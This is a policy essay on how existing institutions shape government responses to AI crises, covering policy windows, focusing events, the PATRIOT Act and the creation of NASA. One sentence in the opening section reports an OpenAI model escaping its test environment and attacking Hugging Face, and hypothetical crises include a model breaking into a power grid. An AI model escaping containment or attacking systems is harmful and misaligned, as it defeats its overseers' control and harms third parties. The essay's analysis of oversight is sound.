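# How pre-existing institutions shape government responses to AI crises

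## The question and the argument for acting early

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through a mixture of technical standards, voluntary agreements with companies and, in some places, law. Most of this work is slow. An AI crisis is an event that makes AI's strategic or safety stakes obvious and forces a government to act within days or weeks. Examples would be a model breaking into critical infrastructure or a foreign state stealing the most capable system in the world. Officials then have to decide whether the model stays in use, who inspects it, who may see the results and which agency is in charge. The choice of agency tends to determine the others. Some people who work on AI policy think that a civilian AI regulator already in place when the crisis began would keep these decisions from passing to the military and the intelligence services. Others think that the military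 and the intelligence services will make these decisions anyway, or that they should.

The choice of agency greatly affects how much stays secret. In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI politics, Anton Leicht describes how classification reinforces itself, because once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and facilities to act on it, and nobody outside can check. Governments can also withhold civilian findings. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian AI-testing unit in the US Commerce Department, had been ordered to stop publishing its results. Budd pointed out that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had let developers and businesses avoid those models. Some findings should still stay secret, since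 a report on how a model broke into a power grid would also show attackers how to do it.

Legislators, courts and outside experts also stand to lose access. Leicht thinks Congress can still correct course as long as civilian agencies take part. Courts need a statute and reasons to review, which is why Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) calls for any emergency order against an AI company to rest on written findings, expire by a deadline and face judicial review. After an internal OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, independent experts at Redwood Research and METR took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. Leicht suspects that many people who worry about AI safety would have felt much worse if an underequipped intelligence agency had done it.

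Civilian control does not guarantee any of this. In June 2026, two Anthropic models went offline because of an order from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

### Regulators, technical bodies and security agencies

A civilian regulator is a public body outside the military and intelligence services with legal power to tell companies what they must or must not do. A civilian technical body tests and advises but cannot compel anyone. Security agencies are military and intelligence organisations.

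The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US civilian standards agency, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, are technical bodies. CAISI tests frontier models (the most capable of the day) under voluntary agreements with companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is also a technical body, because it tests frontier models for the British government without direct regulatory powers. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the National Security Agency (NSA) as the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, which makes it a security agency. The European Union's AI Office is a civilian regulator, because the EU's AI Act gives it legal powers over the companies that make general-purpose models.

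The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has no dedicated civilian AI regulator. The argument for acting early supports building one.

### The five premises

1. A crisis opens a short period in which large changes of policy are possible.
2. In that period leaders choose mostly among agencies, plans and legal powers that already exist.
3. A civilian regulator with expertise and authority, built beforehand, would be among them.
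4. Leaders would use it and not go around it.
5. It would keep its civilian purpose.

If all five hold, building a civilian regulator early lowers the chance that security agencies take control.

Premises 1 and 2 concern emergencies in general and have the most support. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that the openings emergencies create are brief and unpredictable, and favour organisations with proposals and contacts ready. Chatham House, the London policy institute, accordingly recommends ready-made, modular AI strategies, so that officials can choose the parts that fit the crisis they face.

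*You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026), a memo to AI safety advocates, supports premise 2 by arguing that officials in past crises had no time to think and fell back on what they knew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government turned old reports on intelligence reform into law. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, drew on his academic work on financial panics, and in 2020 Anthony Fauci drew on about thirty years of fighting epidemics. The memo also lists the choice of Iraq as an enemy after 2001, which it calls bad. That example deserves more weight than the memo gives it, because if leaders use whatever plans already exist, they will use bad ones too, and security agencies have many plans ready.

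A few cases picked by an advocate do not establish a rule, and governments also invent new responses in emergencies. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* (2025), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), observes that governments have been quite willing to write new laws when they feel a crisis is unprecedented. Leicht would not deny this, but he worries about what such laws contain. His example is the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that Congress passed hurriedly after September 2001, which moved power towards the executive. If that is typical, a weaker version of premise 2 is enough for the argument: new institutions can appear mid-crisis, but they are worse for civilian oversight than ones that legislators had time to design.

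Premise 3 is partly a matter of lead time. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is unmistakable has probably started too late. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes briefings to American policymakers on frontier AI as infrequent and sanitized, because the government has too few experts to give better ones. Rasser adds that setting up an evaluator and securing the authority to act on its findings are separate problems. Without that authority, officials resort to ill-suited emergency powers, and without a credible evaluator, they issue orders that no validated finding supports. A regulator also has to be able to function when the crisis comes. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Trump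 administration cut the staff of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA by a third while largely sparing the NSA from steep cuts.

Premises 4 and 5 have much less support. Premise 4 is a prediction about what a president or prime minister will do under great pressure, with generals and intelligence chiefs in the room, and a leader may not choose a civilian option just because a good one exists. Premise 5 can fail gradually. Rasser's proposed agency would borrow staff from the NSA and run a classified computing facility. Both are sensible for reviewing dangerous models, but both might also make a civilian agency more like a security one.

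### Who makes the argument

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, come closest to making the whole argument. They propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well later. They warn that "failing to adequately prepare government institutions increases the risk of extremely undemocratic outcomes". They have in mind a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a crash government programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

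They do not fully endorse premise 3, however. They ask for reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing and better hiring, but leave out wider emergency powers because they fear abuse. A government prepared this way would know a great deal but could still lack the authority to act on it. They also say that a Manhattan Project, if one comes, will go better with a prepared government behind it. That seems right, but it is a problem for the argument here, because the capacity they want to build would serve whoever ends up in charge. In a shorter version of the case, Bullock (2026) allows that securitization (presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified) may be inevitable.

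Others support parts of the argument for different reasons. Rasser wants a statutory review agency mainly so that companies and allies can predict what Washington will do. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes enlarging CAISI within the Commerce Department and having it coordinate the response to AI crises. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends a plan for slow and open AI development, partly by arguing that it would give the public and the "non-security branches" of government time to respond. The post recommends taking low-risk, reversible steps early.

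Leicht is the most interesting case because he accepts most of what the sceptics believe. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks the security risks are real, the state is strong, and securitization will happen, but that people can still affect whether AI ends up "exclusively" with the intelligence agencies. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators each to hold some of the power, and he wants a modest federal law soon, even if acting quickly makes it somewhat worse. On this view, a civilian body succeeds if it keeps a role in decisions, which is a less demanding standard than keeping security agencies out.

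### Who rejects it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known statement of the rival view in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the national security state would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people supported the idea. This could happen without nationalization, for example if the companies merged more or less voluntarily and worked with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. *Soft Nationalization* predicts a more gradual process, in which the government uses one policy tool after another as its security worries grow, until regulation and nationalization are hard to tell apart. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* adds that in a perceived crisis "government does what it wants", and that existing American laws look broad enough to let it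 take control.

If that last remark is right, premise 4 is false. But the prediction does not distinguish between security agencies being heavily involved and security agencies making the decisions. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises believable, including the claim that AI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a takeover follows from them. The events Leicht describes in 2026 also look more like the arrangement in *Soft Nationalization* than an AI Manhattan Project. Companies delayed releases because officials asked them to, without clear legal authority, and such a loose arrangement does not settle which officials make the requests.

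Aschenbrenner also thinks security control is warranted. He argues that private companies cannot protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what amounts to a weapon. He expects the decisive year to feel like a war, with officials making life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous data, and he fears that regulation "simply won't be up to the nature of the challenge". One can accept much of this and still want a civilian in charge. In Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, insisted that the NSA must have the most capable hacking tools, but said in the same appearance that the Commerce Department should have a role. Budd likewise praised the NSA's expertise and asked for CAISI to work alongside it. A senior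 NSA official said that the agency wanted access to all AI models, which Defense One (2026) noted might mean using a company's own service, running a copy on government systems, or testing the security of classified networks. None of these requires the NSA to decide what a company may release.

Other sceptics doubt that a weak civilian body changes anything, and they cite CAISI as evidence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. No one in the federal government or the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. This is strong evidence against relying on a technical body, but weaker evidence against a regulator, since CAISI never had the authority that premise 3 requires. Authority is not the only thing that matters,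 however. Transformer judges that the British institute, which also lacks regulatory powers, has more influence across its government, with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

The last objection is that the regulator itself is the danger. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and might roll back the gains of the Enlightenment. Winter and Bullock treat a version of this as a serious constraint, and answer that elected branches must supervise any new agency. Rasser replies that the alternative is worse, since the June shutdown began when one company's chief executive gave a cabinet secretary a private report about a competitor. That is a fair criticism of the status quo, but it does not rule out a future president using a strong regulator for other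 purposes.

### How the premises combine

Some invented numbers help show how much the disagreement matters. Suppose premises 1 and 2 are true, premise 3 has a probability of 0.7, premise 4 has a probability of 0.7 if premise 3 is true, and premise 5 has a probability of 0.7 if premises 3 and 4 are both true. The probability that premises 3, 4 and 5 are all true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about a third.

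The benefit is smaller than that third, because civilians might have kept control without a regulator. Suppose they would keep control in 20% of crises without a regulator and in 90% with one if all three premises hold, and that a regulator makes no difference if any premise fails. Building one then raises the chance of civilian control by 0.343 × (0.9 − 0.2), or about 24 percentage points. If civilians would keep control in 60% of crises without a regulator, the gain is about 10 points. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's outlook might give premise 4 a probability of 0.1, which would reduce the gain to about 3 points at the 20% baseline.

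Winter and Bullock would probably still build the regulator for a gain of only 3 points. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit justifies the money, and Rasser cites an estimate of about $84 million a year for a properly equipped CAISI. But a regulator that loses its civilian purpose may make things worse, as well as waste money. With the original numbers, leaders use the regulator and it fails premise 5 about 15% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). If civilians always lose control in those cases, the gain falls only from 24 points to 21 at the 20% baseline, but from 10 points to between 1 and 2 at the 60% baseline.

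## Policy windows and sudden policy change

Long before the debate about AI, political scientists studying health care, transport, nuclear power and disasters developed the idea that crises open brief opportunities for change, and that leaders respond with whatever is ready. Their evidence supports weaker versions of premises 1 and 2 than people who write about AI crises tend to assume.

### Kingdon's three streams

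John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three steps in policymaking can happen in any order: noticing a problem, asking experts for solutions and choosing the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises his account as three "streams" of activity that mostly run separately.

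The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want the government to fix. Officials can attend seriously to only a few of them. The policy stream consists of solutions that researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups propose, criticise and revise, often for years. Most proposals fail, and those that last tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to both specialists and politicians. The politics stream consists of the public mood, election results, pressure from organised groups and the beliefs of whoever holds office.

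A policy window is the short period in which the three streams meet, so that people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and those in power want to adopt it. Somebody usually has to connect the streams, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They may be politicians, lobbyists or officials, and they spend time and money on a favourite solution while they wait for a problem they can attach it to. The solution is often older than the problem, and its supporters may have designed it for something else. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers already know that a solution exists. If so, having a regulator or a bill ready could help keep a window open.

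According to *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, a policy window can close when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, an important official leaves, or advocates fail to agree on a single proposal. A window can also close when another problem takes over the news. Cairney and Zahariadis think most windows close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon got the idea of separate streams from Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who published a "garbage can" model of decisions in organisations in 1972, with universities in mind. In the model, a pending decision is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have, and the outcome depends on what is in the bin at the time. Some of the contents are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". In their computer simulations, organisations often made decisions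 without solving any problem, either because they decided before a problem was attached to the decision or because the problem had become attached to a different one.

An agency with a plan ready has an advantage even if the plan fits the crisis badly, and a well-designed agency gains no extra advantage from its design. This is less reassuring than the conclusion advocates of preparation usually draw from Kingdon.

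Kingdon was describing ordinary American lawmaking, in which a president can draw attention to an issue but struggles to get a solution through Congress. Cairney and Zahariadis note that foreign policy may be an exception. Many AI crises could fall under it. For example, a president who treats the theft of a frontier model as a foreign attack needs far fewer people to agree before acting.

### Which shocks change policy

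Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, all sudden events that can open a policy window. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) defines a "potential focusing event" as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until some time afterwards. In his own studies, he looked at the two years after an event.

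Concentrated harm gets more attention than scattered harm, which is why politicians respond more strongly to a plane crash than to the same number of deaths in separate car accidents. They would likewise probably respond more strongly to one AI-caused blackout than to thousands of AI-assisted frauds.

Whether people can see the damage also matters. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, television showed oiled animals in a famous wilderness. Environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before, and the oil industry testified less. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, ending more than a decade of deadlock. By contrast, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. Nuclear companies were willing to discuss it in Congress because they could argue that their backup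 systems had worked. An AI accident might easily resemble Three Mile Island. If a model escapes a test environment and does little harm, its developer can credit the safeguards, even if critics attribute the outcome to luck.

Birkland now thinks that a big event often becomes a symbol that each side interprets in its own way, though he used to think that it made its own causes clear. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding, among other things. Congress passed harsher penalties and school security measures because it had the power and the votes for these. This is good evidence for premise 2, since the tools that the government already had determined which explanation of the shooting it acted on.

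Severity alone does not determine how much policy changes after a crisis. The nuclear disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both have the top rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but after Fukushima they produced only a non-binding action plan.

Premise 1 is therefore a claim about what can happen. Birkland thinks focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new policies by themselves. He also admits that his theory works backwards from outcomes, and the same is true of most work on the three streams. Researchers who find a large change can always conclude that a window was open, and if they find no change, they can conclude that a stream was missing. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459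 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later chapters on his framework, but only 334 that applied it. They also repeat an earlier complaint that researchers share terms but not definitions. They and others are now trying to test common hypotheses, but nobody can yet use the model to predict which AI incident will lead to a law.

### What can be "lying around"

Advocates of preparation often quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The line comes from his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he argued that a book like his could only keep an option available until events made people want it. He thought opinion had moved his way since the 1950s because of experience, such as the Vietnam War and disappointing welfare programmes, and not because of anything he or his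 allies had published.

According to the same preface, the government had ended only one of the fourteen activities that Friedman called unjustified in 1962, the military draft, twenty years later. In many of the other areas, it had moved further from his principles. Ending the draft also had more behind it than an available idea, because President Nixon set up a commission, with Friedman as a member, that worked out how an all-volunteer army could replace the draft.

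"Ideas" is too loose a word for what governments have available when a crisis arrives. They may have only an idea, or they may have a drafted text, a legal power or a staffed agency, and each leaves a different amount of work to do before they can act.

| What already exists | What someone must still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Write it up, pass it into law, hire people to carry it out | Friedman's case against the draft |
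| A drafted text | Get a legislature to pass it, then carry it out | The surveillance proposals behind the PATRIOT Act |
| A legal power | Decide to use it, and find people who can use it well | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power, which dates from 1932 |
| A staffed agency | Tell it what to do, within whatever powers it has | CAISI |

An AI crisis forces decisions within days or weeks, and even a very fast legislature can miss that deadline. Two of the three prepared proposals that gabsherm discusses passed at very different speeds. Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue plan in April 2008, and Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) about two weeks after receiving a three-page bill that September, even though the House voted it down once. That might just be fast enough for an AI crisis. A law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks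 took much longer. It drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020, but Congress didn't pass it until 2022, more than a year after the hack, which would be too late in an AI crisis.

This is why a civilian regulator needs both legal power and staff. The Federal Reserve had both in 2008. CAISI has staff but no power to compel companies. The Commerce Department had legal power under the export-control law it used in June 2026, but nobody had designed that law for judging whether a model is safe. A regulator with both can also act when no policy window opens. If Birkland is right that many shocks change no laws, this hinders advocates of a new bill much more than an agency that can already issue orders.

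A drawback of broadly worded legal powers is that officials can use them for something other than the plan that justified them. The Treasury asked for authority under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to buy troubled mortgage assets. Within two weeks of getting it, officials announced that they would use the money to buy shares in banks. Most economists thought this was an improvement, but a future president could similarly use an AI regulator's powers for purposes outside the original plan.

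### Punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon explained how a single policy change happens. In 1993 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy in one field can stay nearly still for decades and then change abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium and attributed it to limited attention. A government handles hundreds of issues at once by leaving each to a small group of specialists, because presidents and whole legislatures can deal with only a few at a time.

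In their terms, a policy image is the common understanding of what an issue is about. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which people have seen as a popular product that creates jobs, a legal but harmful habit, and the cause of an epidemic. A policy venue is an institution with authority to decide, such as a committee, an agency or a court. A policy monopoly is a small group that controls an issue because everyone else accepts the group's image of it and leaves the venue to the group.

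American nuclear power shows how a change in a technology's public image can change which institutions control policy on it. In Birkland's summary, people once saw nuclear power as cheap, abundant and safe, and two bodies, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a joint committee of Congress, dominated policy. By the mid-1970s many people saw it as a risky technology that needed careful regulation, which gave other congressional committees a reason to claim a role. Their hearings produced more criticism, which drew in still more institutions. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

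The Three Mile Island accident happened five years after this change, though many people think it was the cause. By then a dedicated safety regulator existed, and President Carter sent one of its officials, Harold Denton, to the plant as his personal representative. The example strongly supports the case for early action. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, because no foreign enemy was involved and the security agencies had little reason to want the job.

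A change in how people see an issue can also move it towards security agencies. People who think of a frontier model as office software will expect the Commerce Department to oversee it, but if they come to see it as a cyberweapon, they will expect the NSA to be involved.

Researchers have looked for punctuated equilibrium in government budgets, where they can measure it. If spending responded smoothly to many unrelated pressures, the yearly percentage changes would form roughly a bell curve. Across about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008, most yearly changes fell between a 5% cut and a 15% rise, but very large changes were far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

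Imagine a government with 100 programmes. In one year 48 of them grow by 2%, 48 shrink by 2%, two grow by 50% and two shrink by 50%. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 10 percentage points. A bell curve with the same average and spread would look very different:

| Size of the change, up or down | Imaginary government | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | 96 programmes | about 16 |
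| Between 2% and 50% | 0 | about 84 |
| 50% or more | 4 | almost none |

Statisticians summarise this shape with a number called kurtosis. To calculate it, they average the fourth powers of the distances from the mean and divide by the square of the variance. Any bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while the imaginary government's is about 23. Real budgets are less extreme but have the same tall peak and fat tails.

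According to *A general empirical law of public budgets*, budget changes in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, follow a power function, meaning the frequency of changes falls fairly slowly as their size increases. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, later warned against reading power laws too readily into such data. The exact formula is therefore in doubt, but the claim that budgets combine many tiny changes with a few huge ones does not depend on it.

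*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, attributes most of the pattern of long stability and sudden change to institutional friction, the effort it takes to turn public priorities into decisions. When many people must agree, policy stays the same for longer and then changes by a larger amount.

The American system has a lot of friction. If large changes there mostly follow shocks, Congress is unlikely to create a powerful AI regulator in quiet times, which is when advocates of acting early want one. They can reply that Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without an accident to prompt it, or hope that a small AI scare comes before a large one. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 worked a little like a small scare. Several governments, including the American and British ones, founded AI safety institutes within about two years, but these were technical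 bodies rather than regulators.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

The PATRIOT Act is the standard example of a law assembled from existing proposals. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft about a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House passed the final bill on 24 October by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1. President Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

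Birkland judges that conservatives had sought much, and perhaps most, of the PATRIOT Act's content for years because they wanted tougher criminal law and better intelligence gathering. Democrats had also asked for some of the same powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration sought wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone instead of covering a single line. Congress refused in 1996 and agreed in 1998, but only for criminal cases. The PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to intelligence investigations. In 2000 the Clinton administration also proposed updating an old law, which let investigators record the numbers a telephone dialled, to cover the internet. Congress did not pass the proposal then, but it included a version in the PATRIOT Act.

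Other parts of the PATRIOT Act had similar histories. A 1998 law let the FBI obtain records in intelligence cases from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car-rental firms. The Act widened this to cover "any tangible things" from anyone. It also included much of a bill against international money laundering that had cleared a House committee in 2000 but never passed.

Congress did more than combine old bills. It set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which the administration had not wanted. Still, the provisions above fit premise 2 closely, because officials took proposals that had failed for lack of support and resubmitted them when support was suddenly plentiful.

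Congress expanded wiretapping powers before anyone had properly investigated the September 11 attacks. It created the 9/11 Commission more than a year after the attacks, and the commission's report appeared in 2004. The hijackers had carried small blades through airport checkpoints and broken into cockpits that did not lock. Aviation specialists had known about both weaknesses for years, and Congress dealt with them in separate legislation. Wiretapping addressed at most some of the failures that let the plot succeed, but drafts of the wiretapping provisions already existed.

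That separate legislation is the best counterexample to premise 2 from the same months. In November 2001, about ten weeks after the attacks, Congress created a new civilian agency, the Transportation Security Administration, to take over airport screening. So legislators can build an agency during a crisis, but they gave this one a year to replace the private screeners, and the government moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security soon afterwards. A civilian AI agency that took a year to staff would miss the decisions this argument is about. Even the six and a half weeks before Bush signed the Patriot Act were too long for the White House, which authorised surveillance outside the existing statute in the meantime.

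### Prepared texts and institutions in past crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), applies this thinking to AI. It argues that binding international rules on AI have stalled and may become possible only after a crisis. Based on a study of three earlier crises, it concludes that governments do best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems.

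In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries had legal powers, trained staff and a shared understanding of how bank failures spread. Chatham House says these made a fast response possible, though it grants that people still dispute how successful the response was. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had experts and a network but no enforcement powers, and governments mostly acted independently. The two cases illustrate the difference between a regulator and a technical body fairly well.

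In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, it had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. Chatham House treats this as a success for expertise. However, the centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, so the institution that was ready and effective in the crisis most like an AI crisis was a security agency.

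The evidence on prepared texts is thinner. Chatham House's main example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had a draft on cutting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments agreed to it in Kigali in 2016. But political alignment changed in the meantime, and no crisis was involved. Chernobyl is a better example. The International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on reporting nuclear accidents and on mutual assistance, and negotiators based the two treaties of 1986 on them. But the agency itself probably mattered as much as the guidelines, because it gave Soviet and Western officials a place to negotiate that both sides already accepted.

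Chatham House also argues that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, experts already have standing in the field, and some means of coordination exists. An AI failure that froze banks everywhere might meet these conditions. A foreign state's theft of an American model would not, because one country would gain what another lost. Security agencies also have the best claim to take charge in that sort of crisis.

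### Preparing for an AI crisis

Writers on AI safety have begun to plan for such moments, which they often call "warning shots", meaning events serious enough to reveal a greater danger without being catastrophic themselves. According to gabsherm, think tanks have already produced most of the necessary policy proposals, but advocates lack the trust of congressional staff, proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and a clear account of the problem that people have heard before the crisis starts. Companies are well ahead, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. Other advocates want every AI organisation to keep a detailed task list for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. Some fear that a hasty law might restrict the release of powerful models but leave companies free to keep training them out of sight.

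This advice is sensible for people outside government, but it mostly concerns ideas and drafted texts, which are what outsiders can produce. Chatham House goes further and recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response, and giving governments emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions, subject to judicial and public scrutiny. Those powers might include demanding data from companies and temporarily restricting their operations. Someone still has to persuade a legislature to approve these measures before the crisis, and in the United States the friction that True and colleagues describe makes that difficult.

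The examples that advocates use also have a selection problem. gabsherm's three cases, TARP, the cyber-reporting law and the PATRIOT Act, all ended in legislation. A fair test would also count the prepared proposals that nobody adopted, and Friedman's list suggests there are a great many.

gabsherm does make one admission that deserves more attention. In all three cases the winning proposals came through relationships inside government. Security agencies are already inside. Military commands write and update contingency plans as part of their ordinary work, while civilian agencies often have to do such planning on top of their other duties. Nothing in Kingdon's account favours civilian solutions over military ones, and the garbage can model suggests that having a solution to hand may count for more than having the right one.

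Calling a crisis a security threat can also bring practical advantages. Chatham House reports that British policymakers framed COVID-19 this way and could then deploy resources otherwise unavailable to them. A minister who wants money and speed in an AI crisis may choose the same framing, regardless of their views on civilian control.

If leaders use whatever is ready, much depends on which agency is better prepared. In the United States, neither the NSA nor CAISI clearly is. The NSA has far more staff and secure facilities than CAISI, but it has no general power to tell AI companies what they may release. When the government wanted to stop two models in June 2026, it used a power belonging to the Commerce Department.

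## Path dependence: how atomic energy and space were assigned

Under Premise 3, a civilian body built before a crisis would be among the options when the crisis comes. Two American cases from the start of the Cold War come closest to testing this. The United States had no permanent civilian body for atomic energy when it dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, but it had a 42-year-old civilian aeronautics agency when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Congress put a civilian agency in charge both times, but the two agencies turned out very differently.

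### Increasing returns and critical junctures

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves the term "path dependence" for processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because switching to an alternative becomes increasingly difficult. Social scientists often use the term more loosely, to mean only that earlier events affected later ones. Pierson objects that this looser use says little more than that history matters. It does not imply that a path is hard to leave, since an early event can provoke a reaction against itself.

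He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from 50% to about 67%. Once the urn holds fifty of each colour, drawing a red ball raises the share only from 50% to about 50.5%. The proportions eventually settle, but they can settle almost anywhere, depending largely on the first few draws.

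Government agencies have the features that economists associate with increasing returns. They are expensive to set up, and their staff get better at the work with practice. Contractors, congressional committees and other agencies arrange their own work around them, and people who expect an agency to last invest in dealing with it. Pierson thinks politics is more prone to increasing returns than markets are, because politicians have short time horizons, few competitors can displace a bad institution, and the rules usually make it hard to change the status quo. Increasing returns would protect whichever agency got the job of handling AI first, whether civilian or military.

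A critical juncture is the period in which such a path begins. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a relatively short time in which choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. This implies that the same choices would have had less effect a few years earlier or later, which is a stronger claim than that history matters. A juncture is critical only for a particular institution. The months after Sputnik, for example, were critical for the space programme but not for the way the government made nuclear weapons. Unlike most writers on the subject, Capoccia and Kelemen allow that a critical juncture can end with nothing changed, as long as change was a real possibility.

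They suggest judging how critical a juncture was by how much it raised the probability of the eventual outcome and how long its effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. A decision made years before the outcome that raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can matter more than one made a few hours before that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95.

### Space: from NACA to NASA

In 1957, the existing civilian agency was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Congress had founded in 1915. It had about 8,000 staff and a research budget of over $100 million, and researched flight for aircraft companies and the armed forces.

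*The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (Finan, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Finan's father led the Budget Bureau team that coordinated the drafting of the new law, so he may give the Bureau too much credit, but he relies heavily on archives and interviews. The Bureau, which advised the president on how to organise the government, compared four options in early February 1958.

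The first option was to leave the whole space programme with the Defense Department. The department's leaders assumed this would happen, and they had a good argument, since the armed services and their contractors already had most of the rocket scientists and test facilities. The Army's missile commander and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun warned that civilian control would waste time. The Bureau replied that civilian projects had little to do with the Pentagon's main mission, and that the two sides could cooperate without sharing a boss.

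The second option was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which wanted the job and had the support of some influential members of Congress. The Bureau rejected it because the AEC specialised in one form of energy and rockets were expected to run on chemical fuel. Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed the third, a new Department of Science and Technology, but the Bureau thought it would take too long to set up. The fourth was to build a new agency around NACA.

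This looks like good evidence for premise 2. The Bureau had an informal rule of relying on existing institutions wherever possible, and it rejected the one option that meant starting from nothing partly because of the delay. NACA had also campaigned for the work, claiming that its 1915 statute already covered space. But Finan cites an earlier study, based on interviews with the people involved, which found that the Bureau wrote up the four options partly to justify choosing NACA, a decision it had more or less already made.

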